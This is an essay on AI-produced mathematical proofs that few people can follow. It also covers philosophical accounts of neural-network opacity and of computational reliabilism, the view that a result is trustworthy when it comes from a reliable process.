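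In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate but that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. He quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. To her, the paper felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". It cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, even though other theorems seemed to rule them out. She asked OpenAI's model Astra exactly what a central component did, and it put the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

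Moshkovitz still learned a good deal in one evening. The conjecture was true, as she had always believed. The paper also proves some of the conjecture's main consequences without relying on the conjecture itself. The proof depends on a new error-detecting code, which is built recursively and is unlike the codes that researchers in the field normally use. She called it "alien craziness" and thought there might still be a proof based on a more natural code.

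*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of new techniques in the October results, summarizes this component in a few lines. The component contains a nonlinear rule that gives each long string of bits a short label. A certain kind of random disturbance rarely changes the label, but it changes the output of any sufficiently rich linear rule (one that just adds up chosen bits) at least one time in eight. An initial search found no matching earlier construction, although the survey connects the component with work by Khot and Saket and by Minzer and Zheng.

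The formal proof takes up 475 Lean files, but specialists can skip some of them because they prove well-known theorems from scratch. The proof is hard to follow mainly because of an unfamiliar idea and bad writing, and better writing would remove part of the difficulty. Moshkovitz's complaint about the citations illustrates what the certificate leaves out. The kernel would have rejected the proof if it had misused an earlier result, so the proof does get around the apparent obstacles. The certificate does not show how it does so, which researchers also want to know because it would help with the next problem.

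### Long proofs and proofs that people have digested

Length is the obvious problem with Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which he produced in November with one of Anthropic's models. The original hypothesis says that all the zeros of interest of a function that governs how the primes are spread out lie on a single line, and the generalized version extends this to a family of related functions. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, day and night, a person would need about 200 days just to look at them. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

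At 50 pages a day, someone could finish those pages in about 14 years. That is far less than the 29,000 years for a climate run, but it is hardly a reasonable time, and the reader might well have lost track of the argument by the end. The proof probably contains shorter ideas that people can extract. Tao notes, from a very early look, that it seems to draw on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large project that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. He expects that digesting the proof will take some time.

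Number theorists made faster progress with a weaker result from October, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of interest lies within 3/8 of the line. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through the proof and were surprised that it needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Roman Sauer recounts a similar experience with two other October proofs in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Both use a trick that he had applied in his own work, on problems he thought could not be further apart. These proofs were less opaque to Dunn and Sauer because they already knew some of the techniques.

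People understood an earlier AI proof on the day of its release. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians immediately published a short version that they had checked themselves, and traced its crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians. Within weeks, people had substantially improved on the result (Quanta Magazine, 2026), which is good evidence that they understood the proof, since they could say how to change the construction to get a better answer.

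### Arriving without the journey

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a certified answer is not enough to solve a mathematical problem. They distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can share and use. A logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, as saying that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

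De Toffoli and Duede reserve the name "genuine proof" for arguments that have both qualities, which repeats Tymoczko's mistake. It is simpler to agree with Teller that the Lean files are proofs, and to add that mathematicians want more than proofs. De Toffoli and Duede's historical point still holds if we use the word this way. Mathematicians have even begun to reverse the order of work by using Lean to claim a theorem before they have an explainable write-up, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September.

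In a February 2026 interview, Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops you at your destination, so that you miss "all the benefits of the journey itself" (quoted in Crooked Timber). A few days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that solving the problem would make little difference to weather forecasting or other practical work on fluids, where people already know what their numerical methods can do. The problem was valuable mainly as a source of new mathematics, and he feared that a largely AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose.

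Something like this has happened without AI. Thurston recalled that in the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the field. He had written for readers who already shared his background, and few people could learn his way of thinking from the papers. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching the ideas. The Erdős result shows that people can also come to understand the ideas after a result has been proved, provided they are interested and have the right background.

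But there may not be enough such people. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Several specialists can spend weeks working out what one of them means. Only ten of the proofs came with even a compressed summary of what the model had tried, so readers of the others have no record of which approaches failed.

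## How a neural network computes an answer and what resists following

Anyone who wants to understand the October proofs at least has a written argument to study. The models that produced the proofs are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A training procedure set these numbers, rather than a programmer. Each step of the training, and each step the trained network takes to compute an answer, is arithmetic that a student could do on paper.

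### Training a network with two weights

A very small network can have one input, one node in the middle and one output. It multiplies the input x by a weight w₁, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that value by a second weight w₂ to get the output. Suppose there is only one training example, in which an input of 2 should give an output of 3. If the weights start at 0.5 and 1, the middle node and the output both have a value of 1, so the output is 2 too low.

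To improve the weights, the training program needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. Here it can be the square of the error, which is 4. The program then calculates the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. In the notation of Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, slightly simplified, the rule for updating a weight is

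new wᵢ = wᵢ − εgᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for the weight wᵢ, and ε, the learning rate, is a small number that people choose beforehand. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In this network g₁ is −2ew₂x and g₂ is −2ew₁x, where e is the amount by which the output falls short. That makes g₁ equal to −8 and g₂ equal to −4. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ rises by 0.4 and w₂ by 0.2.

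| Updates | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.98 | 0.0005 |

A large language model learns in much the same way from an enormous amount of text. At each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, and certainty gives zero. The program averages the loss over a batch of text, updates every weight with a refined version of the same rule, and moves to the next batch.

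### A forward pass through 70 billion weights

The weights stay fixed after training. Computing an output from an input is called a forward pass. A language model first turns each token of the text into a list of several thousand numbers. Each of its dozens of layers multiplies these lists by tables of weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and applies a simple function similar to the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts again.

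Engineers can inspect every multiplication in this process. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that the computation is explicit and could in theory be printed out. Søgaard contrasts this with a doctor whose previous sleep apnoea patients all happened to have bushy eyebrows. If the doctor diagnoses sleep apnoea in another patient with bushy eyebrows, nobody can print out the doctor's reasoning to see whether the eyebrows influenced the diagnosis, and the doctor may not know either.

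The printout would be long. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. At one a second, a person would need more than 4,400 years. At 50 operations a page, the printout for one token would fill 2.8 billion pages. An answer of 300 words has about 400 tokens, which brings the work to some 1.8 million years, and this leaves out the extra arithmetic of mixing in earlier tokens. On Humphreys's definition, then, a forward pass through a large model is essentially opaque to people for the same reason as a long climate run. (It is not chaotic in the way that the weather is, since it goes through a fixed number of layers and stops.)

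### Weights that nobody gave a meaning

In HadCM3, a given number in the computer's memory represents the air temperature in a given cell, because the programmers decided so before the first run. The clerks who checked the climate run could therefore say what each update was about, even if they could not say why the sea rose by 0.44 metres. In a neural network such as the language model, people decide what the inputs and outputs stand for, but they assign no meaning to the weights or to the values in between. Søgaard calls this property instrumentality.

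The network with two weights shows that a single weight may mean little on its own. If w₁ had started at 1 and w₂ at 0.5, two updates would have taken them to 1.35 and 1.10, the reverse of the values in the table, and the trained network would give the same output for every input. Any two positive weights whose product is 1.5 would fit the example perfectly, so it makes no sense to ask what the 1.35 stands for. In larger networks, one can also rearrange the nodes of a layer, along with their weights, without changing any output. Søgaard notes that even ten items can be arranged in more than 3.5 million ways.

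Many of the numbers that modellers tune in climate simulations also lack a clear physical meaning. But the other terms in the simulations' equations represent temperatures, pressures and amounts of water, whereas nearly everything between a neural network's input and output lacks a clear physical meaning.

Values without an assigned meaning may still carry information about the world, but it can be difficult to find out what that information is. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, introduced the term "representational opacity" for cases where a system represents things in a way that people cannot interpret. (This is Rafael Alvarado, not Ramón Alvarado, who wrote *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*.) They describe representations whose features "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts" and ask whether some of them are permanently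 unknowable (quoted in Ratti 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*).

Ratti explains that Humphreys, in later work, called the representations in deep networks (networks with many layers) distributed and implicit. In a distributed representation, many nodes together represent a feature, and each node helps represent many features. For example, a network that sorts pictures of animals might have two nodes that fur raises equally, while stripes raise the first and lower the second by the same amount. If the nodes read 3 and 1, the picture contains fur at a strength of 2 and stripes at a strength of 1, although neither node stands for fur or for stripes. The representation is also implicit, because a person has to transform the readings to recover the features, here by taking half their sum and half their difference. That is easy for someone who already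 knows which features to look for, but nobody supplies that list for a real network, and it may include features for which people have no word.

People may eventually come to know something they don't yet have a word for. Scientists have often named a quantity only after finding a use for it. But lacking the word makes a practical difference. In Ratti's example, psychiatrists who study brain scans can give a program measurements they have chosen, such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They can then discuss its results in the terms of their field. A network that works from the raw images constructs its own measurements, and a psychiatrist may not know what they measure.

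A complete list of weights would therefore be the wrong thing to study, even for someone with time to read it. Zednik (2019) makes this point about Humphreys's phrase "epistemically relevant elements" in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. Developers can usually look up all the weights, yet they are often the first to ask for explanations. Zednik suggests that the relevant elements depend on who is asking. If a bank uses a program to estimate the risk of a loan, a teller needs to know what the input fields and the risk score mean, while an engineer who wants to improve the program may need to know what its internal representations capture. Philosophers disagree about whether networks represent their subject matter as scientific models do, a dispute that *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) takes up.

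Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerates the consequences of opacity. A network may sort tumours into molecular types without anyone being able to infer a biological mechanism from it. That is a serious loss for a biologist who wants to explain cancer, but one who only wants the classification can compare it with clinical and laboratory measurements.

### Four ways of dividing up opacity

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and the mathematics of learning, which involves very many variables at once, does not suit human reasoning.

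Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person could know about a computation, which may be the algorithm, how programmers implemented it in code, or how that code ran on particular hardware and data. Two people might agree completely about the algorithm and still get different results because their machines rounded differently.

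The philosopher Florian Boge separates *how* a network learns from *what* it has learned. In a 2014 test on simulated particle collisions, for example, Baldi and colleagues gave a deep network only basic measurements, such as the particles' momenta, and it did better than older methods. Adding quantities that physicists derive from such measurements, like the mass of a particle that had already decayed, helped only a little. They concluded that the network had already extracted the information in those quantities from the basic measurements. They could recognise what it had learned because they knew the physics behind the simulated data. Boge worries about cases where a network picks out something new and nobody knows what to look for.

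Søgaard defines two kinds of opacity. A network has inference opacity if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training opacity if they cannot say how its training data led to its weights. Stein and Raidl similarly distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity.

| | What is divided | Kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Causes of opacity | Secrecy; lack of technical skill; mathematics unsuited to human reasoning |
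| Creel | Things a person could know | The algorithm; its realisation in code; a particular run |
| Boge | Questions about learning | How the network learns; what it has learned |
| Søgaard | Things experts cannot explain | Why an input leads to an output; how data led to the weights |
| Stein and Raidl | Things people do not understand | The trained network's predictions; the process of learning |

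Boge's "how", Søgaard's training opacity and Stein and Raidl's learning opacity overlap most clearly. Stein and Raidl's term is the broadest because it also covers large-scale events during training, such as grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after memorising its training examples.

Boge's "what" is close to inference opacity, but a network can have one without the other. Ratti mentions networks that classify scans as cancerous from something non-medical in the image. A hospital might discover that its network relies on a mark left by one scanner. It would then know what the network had learned but still be unable to follow how the layers detect the mark. Søgaard separates the two for another reason, which is that Boge believes the "what" kind is unique to deep networks, whereas inference opacity also affects other large statistical models. Stein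 and Raidl do not draw the distinction, and describe prediction opacity both as ignorance of the reasons for a prediction and as ignorance of the patterns that the network encodes.

Søgaard places both of his kinds of opacity in Creel's first category, so a network could still have either one even if its code and hardware were fully transparent. Both also fall under Burrell's third source. Burrell's other two sources have no counterpart in the later schemes, which assume an expert with full access. A company that publishes its model's weights removes some of the secrecy, but this only puts outsiders in the same position as the company's own engineers.

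### Søgaard's five suspects

Søgaard considers five properties that people have blamed for the opacity of deep networks. These networks are large, compute with continuous values, are nonlinear (doubling an input need not double the output), have internal parameters with no assigned meaning, and learn incrementally, from batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard tests which of these properties is enough to make a model opaque by taking a model that everyone considers transparent, adding one property, and asking whether it stays transparent.

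Two examples of transparent models are a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and naive Bayes. Naive Bayes might classify film reviews by counting how often each word occurs in favourable and unfavourable ones and combining the resulting probabilities. It computes with continuous values, so using them is not enough to make a model opaque.

Decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard's example puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other, which no linear rule can do, yet anyone can follow the tree. The nonlinear functions in networks are often simple too. Suppose a first step turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. If the result is above 15, a second step multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. A reader can work out that the output is x up to 15, 4x + 3 above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. A chain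 of hundreds of such steps would be too hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to size.

Søgaard treats nodes without an assigned meaning as compound variables. Physicists multiply volume by density to get mass, and a decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to follow than one that splits on volume. A few such compounds therefore don't make a model harder to follow.

That leaves size and incremental learning. Someone can explain how a naive Bayes model classified a short review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. With thousands of words, each with its own weight, the explanation becomes too long to take in, so Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference opacity. It is not sufficient for training opacity, because a person can still work out any single probability by counting words in the training data. Incremental learning is sufficient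 for training opacity, unless the algorithm guarantees the same final model whatever the order of the data, as the decision-tree method ID5R does. But it is not sufficient for inference opacity, because a network could in principle get exactly the same weights from a random draw instead of training, and its answers would be just as easy or hard to explain.

Søgaard's verdict on size needs a qualification, because people can follow some large models. A well-balanced decision tree with a million endpoints reaches any one of them after 20 yes-or-no questions, and those 20 answers explain the result. Size prevents people from following a model when a single answer depends on a large share of its parameters, as each token does in the 70-billion-weight model. Meaning also still matters in a large model. In a naive Bayes model with a billion probabilities, each one belongs to a known word, so someone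 could group the words by topic and report that complaints about the acting mattered most. A network's weights come with no labels by which to group them.

The claim that incremental learning is opaque also depends on the order of the training examples going unrecorded. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at zero, and two conflicting examples with targets of 1 and 3. Each update moves the weight halfway to the current target. If the 1 comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If the 3 comes first, it goes to 1.5 and then to 1.25. The order changes the result, but anyone who knows the order can explain the result, since the later example affects the weight more. Søgaard says that even a network with two weights has training opacity because people either do not store the order or delete it after training, but keeping a log would remove that obstacle.

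For a large network, a log of its training would be too long to use. Søgaard estimates that a summary of the training history would have to cover at least m × n² interactions for n weights and m batches, which is about 5 × 10²¹ per batch for 70 billion weights. A shorter explanation by counting is ruled out because learning is order-sensitive. Size therefore contributes to training opacity in practice, even if it is not sufficient for it.

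### Stein and Raidl on complexity

Stein and Raidl focus on how a neural network learns. Atmospheric scientists can measure the atmosphere's state only roughly and may doubt their equations, but researchers who train a network can have its exact starting weights, the exact update rule and all the data. Stein and Raidl reason that if these researchers still do not understand how the network learns, the cause must lie in the learning process itself. They look for it in three properties that scientists associate with complex systems such as ecosystems.

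The result of training is sensitive to the initial weights, which the training program usually draws at random. Stein and Raidl argue that the method of drawing them matters more than their exact values. In experiments that Glorot and Bengio published in 2010, two methods used the same type of probability distribution with only its parameters changed, yet for one kind of network the error on new examples differed by up to 12 per cent. For comparison, the winning error rate in the standard image-recognition contest fell from 16 to 2.3 per cent between 2012 and 2017. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues described a network that learned when its initial weights were drawn by one method and failed to learn when they were drawn by another.

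One cause of such failures is saturation. A node is saturated when a change in its input hardly changes its output, so training barely changes the weights that feed it. A cut-off at zero can have a similar effect, as in the network with two weights. If w₁ starts at 0.01 and w₂ at 1, the output soon reaches 3. If w₁ starts at −0.01 instead, the middle node stays at zero and both entries of the gradient are zero, so neither weight ever changes.

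Stein and Raidl say that this sensitivity limits what Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding, because researchers can rarely predict, even roughly, how a choice of initial weights will affect training. Researchers have few principled rules for choosing the weights and often have to guess.

The next property is feedback. The update to each weight depends on the gradient, which depends on all the other weights, which are also changing. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey. The number of prey affects how often a predator's hunt succeeds, and successful hunts reduce the number of prey. In nature, such loops often make it impossible to derive a formula for how the parts will behave, so scientists use simulations. Researchers in machine learning can observe the real process instead, but without a usable theory they have to generalise from experiments. Stein and Raidl cite Herrmann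 and colleagues (2024) on the risks of this. Researchers mostly measure performance, leave important concepts vague, use statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold, and tend to design experiments that favour their own method. Some findings have not been reproducible.

The third property is sensitivity to the data, including their order. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its accuracy on new images depended on whether they first trained it on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and for how long. In 2017 Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. This changed the trained network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl add that an explanation of learning might hold for one set of data but not another, though they know of no study that has tested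 this.

### Is some of this opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl infer from these three properties that some opacity may be irreducible, because the properties are fundamental to how networks learn and removing them would produce a different kind of learning. Attempts to reduce opacity, other than by designing interpretable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream". *The Opacity of Descent* similarly argues that the structure of optimization makes it hard to predict, and that researchers understand its solutions only after it finds them.

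The conclusion that the opacity is permanent follows only if people cannot understand these properties without removing them, and several of Stein and Raidl's own examples suggest that they can. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated why one way of drawing initial weights worked and another did not. Suppose each node has n inputs and a cut-off at zero, and the program draws the weights with an average of zero and a variance of v. Each layer then multiplies the average squared signal by nv/2. If v is 1/n, this average halves at every layer, and after 30 layers about a billionth is left. If v is 2/n, it stays the same. The network is as sensitive as ever, but researchers now know which variance to choose and what would go wrong otherwise. Koh and Liang found their invisible alteration by calculating which change to the image would have the greatest effect. A person could not have foreseen the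 result by looking at the picture, but the mathematics made it predictable.

Feedback does not always prevent a derivation either. In the network with two weights, each update adds some multiple of w₂ to w₁ and the same multiple of w₁ to w₂, so each weight's change depends on the other weight. If the steps are very small, the squares of the two weights grow at the same rate, and w₂² − w₁² stays at its starting value of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Training ends when w₁w₂ is 1.5, and only one pair of positive numbers meets both conditions, about 1.08 and 1.39. A person can therefore calculate the final weights from the starting ones without running the training. No such formula covers a large language model, but feedback alone cannot be the reason.

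Stein and Raidl partly concede the point. They acknowledge in a footnote that scientists can describe the total populations of predators and prey analytically even when they cannot describe individual hunts that way. They end by recommending coarse-graining, which Israeli and Goldenfeld applied to cellular automata, as a promising way to simplify machine learning. Researchers have already had some success with it. In 2025, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, whom Stein and Raidl cite for the difficulty of the problem, published an equation for the average path of the weights during training, which smooths out the rapid oscillations. Its predictions closely match what happens in networks that use all their data at every training step.

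The detailed history of billions of weights may well be irreducible, but it is less clear that this matters, because nobody needs that history to know why a network failed to learn or why its error fell more slowly than expected. Pragmatic understanding also depends on the person. Being unable to anticipate a result without calculating is a personal limitation that practice and better theory can reduce, although Stein and Raidl say that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation.

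### One problem or several

These obstacles may not have enough in common to share a name. Greif observes that some writers apply "opacity" to AI systems and others to the situation of the people who face them, so they may not be concerned with the same problems. Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) collects complaints from scientists and commentators, for example that they struggle to predict what a model will do. He treats these complaints as symptoms and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis.

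Beisbart argues that some machine learning models are opaque in Humphreys's sense, and that this is partly why people have difficulty predicting, explaining or understanding them. Other causes include the lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models. He sees two ways to tidy up the terminology. "Opacity" could be an umbrella term for all these difficulties, or it could name one specific problem that does most to produce them.

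"Opacity" as an umbrella term fits the way scientists already talk, but it can suggest that a single remedy would be enough. Publishing a model's weights ends one kind of secrecy, and a log of the batches preserves the order of training, but neither shortens the 4,400 years of arithmetic behind a token. If "opacity" is to name one problem, the lack of higher-level descriptions is a better candidate than the number of steps. Hardly anyone calls the air in an office opaque, although nobody can follow its molecules, because temperature and pressure answer most of the questions people ask about it. For large neural networks, researchers have all the low-level details but are still looking for most of the higher-level quantities that would answer their questions.

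## Grounds for trusting a result that nobody can follow

Someone who only wants a correct answer can often do without such higher-level quantities, but they still need good grounds for believing the computer's result. If justification required following every step, hardly any simulation result would be justified. Durán and Formanek argue that a result is justified if a reliable process produced it, which is the central claim of computational reliabilism.

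### A reliable process

Computational reliabilism adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup, the next cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made the first one by luck. Durán and Formanek hold that people are justified in believing a simulation's result, without following its steps, if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

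In Goldman's version, a person can be justified without knowing that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this leaves out too much of science, since it does not explain why researchers work so hard to test their programs. So they add that a researcher who relies on a test must be able to give reasons for relying on it. For example, the quality of a segregation simulation that starts from a random distribution of households depends on the program that generates the random numbers, so someone has to check that program too. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

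Many such chains end in a case small enough for a person to work through. A programmer can test a pendulum simulation against the formula for small swings, whose derivation is easy to follow. Surveyable reasoning therefore still helps justify the result, but it supports the tests instead of covering the whole run.

Durán argues in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* that revealing an algorithm's inner logic does not justify its outputs, partly because it leads to a regress. This objection is awkward for a reliabilist, whose own chain of checks is also unfinished. But he is right that seeing how a method works is different from knowing that it works. For example, we can see how the pendulum formula works, yet it fails for wide swings.

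### Verification and validation

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and they consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge. In verification, programmers check that the algorithms are correct and that the code works with a particular compiler and machine. They also check each run for wrong input data or steps that are too long.

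A common test is to shorten the time steps and see how the error changes. With Euler's method, making the time steps in the pendulum simulation ten times shorter cuts the error after one swing from about 1 degree to 0.1, as the mathematics of the method predicts. If the error only halved, the programmer would have reason to suspect a mistake.

But suppose the programmer had typed θ where the equation has sin θ. The program would agree with the formula for small swings, because the formula makes the same substitution. For a pendulum released from 90 degrees, the program would give a period about 15 per cent too short. Verification can't rule out mistakes like this in cases with no known solution to compare with, and people usually write simulations for those cases.

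Researchers validate a model by comparing its output with the world. Durán and Formanek quote the engineers William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano, who divide this work into measuring how far the output differs from experimental results, extending that comparison to the conditions in which people will use the model, and deciding whether the model is accurate enough for that use. Extending the comparison is the difficult part, because existing data alone can't establish that new conditions resemble the old ones. For example, the original and corrected versions of CESM2 both match twentieth-century warming but project different amounts of future warming.

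Beisbart objects that validation does not address opacity as Durán and Formanek define it, because their definition concerns only the steps from the model's assumptions to its output. Surveying these steps would justify only the conditional claim that if the climate started in this state and obeyed these equations, the sea would rise by 0.44 metres. It would not show whether the real climate obeys the equations. Some simulations have no real target, such as one in which particles attract each other through a modified law of gravity. Nobody could validate such a simulation, though programmers could still verify it, and it could be just as opaque as a climate model.

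Beisbart is right about the definition. Validation still belongs in a theory of trust, because people who plan sea walls need to know about the actual sea. But it can't replace verification, since a result may match the data only because two errors cancel.

### Agreement, track records and experts

The next source is robustness. Durán and Formanek follow the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who thinks researchers should compare models that differ in structure, not only in parameters. Researchers should then check whether the models give the same result and look for the shared feature that produces it.

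Their example is Marco Ajelli and colleagues' 2010 comparison of two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and used detailed population data to model their contacts. The other divided the world into cells, assigned each to its nearest airport, and assumed that people within a local population mix evenly. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both simulations. It infected a larger share of the population in the cell-based model, by 5 to 10 per cent, which Ajelli and colleagues attributed to the assumption of even mixing.

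Durán and Formanek go too far when they conclude that there are good reasons to think both models capture the actual timing of an epidemic. The two simulations started from identical initial conditions, so a mistake there could have shifted both peaks together. Agreement between models shows that a result does not depend on the features that differ between them, but it does not rule out a mistake they share.

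Researchers can also point to a record of past successes and failures. Techniques that have worked in many simulations make the next one somewhat more credible, and researchers learn from failures what to avoid. But researchers keep changing their programs, so the record may be for an earlier version, and Durán and Formanek warn that a method that succeeded in one field may be unsuitable for another. Even a clean record doesn't rule out errors, since a program that is wrong 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row.

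The last source, expert knowledge, is rather weak by itself. Experts choose the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect. Ajelli and colleagues had expected a mismatch of 5 to 10 per cent. Durán and Formanek's experts include physicists who know only the theory and programmers who know only the code. The danger is that people look harder for mistakes in results that surprise them. Landman was amazed when his simulation produced a gold wire, and an expert who dismissed the result as a programming error would have been wrong. Durán and Formanek concede that climate scientists have to rely more on expert knowledge than on validation, because they have so little data to validate against.

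They do not say how to measure the strength of these sources or how to combine them. A researcher can therefore use their account to list the evidence for a simulation, but not to decide whether that evidence is enough.

### What counts as the process, and where it has been tested

A process can be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. The run that gave 0.44 metres was a computer simulation, a climate simulation, a run of HadCM3, and a projection of sea level over 110 years. Each category has its own success rate, and nobody knows the rate for the last one because the period it covers ends in 2100. A description that fits only this run has a success rate of either zero or 100 per cent, which doesn't show whether the process is reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it among the main objections to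 reliabilism.

The problem also affects a case that *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) uses to extend computational reliabilism to machine learning. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, which it did with about 95 per cent accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the real labels correlated with some pattern in the photographs, but neither test could show what that pattern was.

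Durán still considers the network unreliable. He argues that researchers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and adjusting the settings, and that accuracy does not establish scientific merit. Ptolemy's model of the planets also predicted well, but it was wrong about how they move. Durán therefore wants evidence about the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which a community comes to regard it as reliable.

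By his own definition, however, a reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time, and on these photographs they were. His verdict makes more sense if the process is classifying people in general. Suppose the network is right about 95 per cent of the people in each group. About 730 of the photographs showed people whom the police wanted or a court had convicted, so roughly 93 of every 100 people it called criminals would belong to that group. In a population where only 1 per cent of people belong to it, the figure would be 16 of every 100. (Humphreys has raised the further worry that one grave mistake, such as identifying the wrong suspect, can be enough to stop calling a system reliable, however good its average.)

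An example from cosmology shows how hard it can be to tell where the tested range ends. In 2022 Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network on galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. The network could infer how much matter a universe contained, to within about 10 per cent, from the properties of a single galaxy. But networks trained on galaxies from one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. According to Doboszewski and Elder, the networks' opacity makes it hard to find out why.

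Users of a mercury thermometer know that it stops working when the mercury freezes. In this case, nobody had a comparable reason to say in advance which differences between galaxies would matter. Under reliabilism, people can trust a result without following its steps, but they still need some understanding of the process to judge how far that trust extends.

### How separate imaging methods agreed on a ring

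Trust in the image of the black hole Sagittarius A* rests largely on agreement between imaging methods. Each pair of radio telescopes in the Event Horizon Telescope provides one sample of the source at a time, and the samples are so few that very different images fit them. Every imaging method therefore has to add assumptions, for example that the image is smooth, that the source is compact and that no part of it has negative brightness. These assumptions might produce a ring in the image even if the source has none.

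To guard against this, the collaboration used four programs based on three different approaches, and varied the settings of each. It sorted the resulting images by shape into four groups, three with a ring and one without, and the results as a whole strongly favoured a ring. The bright spots on the ring appeared in different places depending on the method and settings, so the collaboration does not trust their positions. For the earlier image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, the training data for two of the programs included discs, crescents and double blobs as well as rings, which made the programs less likely to find only what theory predicted.

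This is good evidence that the ring is not an artifact of any single program. It is weaker evidence against a fault in the observations, which all the programs used, or in an assumption they shared. Even the assumption that the image is smooth is open to question, because theory predicts that the brightness drops sharply at the ring's inner edge.

Astronomers are interested in machine learning because this work is slow. The collaboration published images of M87's black hole from 2017 data in 2019, from 2018 data in 2024 and from 2021 data in 2025. Planned telescopes will observe for months each year instead of about a week. Doboszewski and Elder see little need for the new methods to be explainable if the methods meet certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must keep track of any bias their choices introduce. For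 familiar tasks, such as observing the same black holes again at the same resolution, the method must also pass tests against established results. For anything new, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

Their example of the familiar kind of task is a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their answers flagged another 2,487 possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Only about 68 per cent were confirmed, but this hardly mattered because the scientists checked what the network found. For the same reason, the example gives limited support to trusting opaque methods, since the network narrowed down where to look and the experts provided the grounds for believing in each trail.

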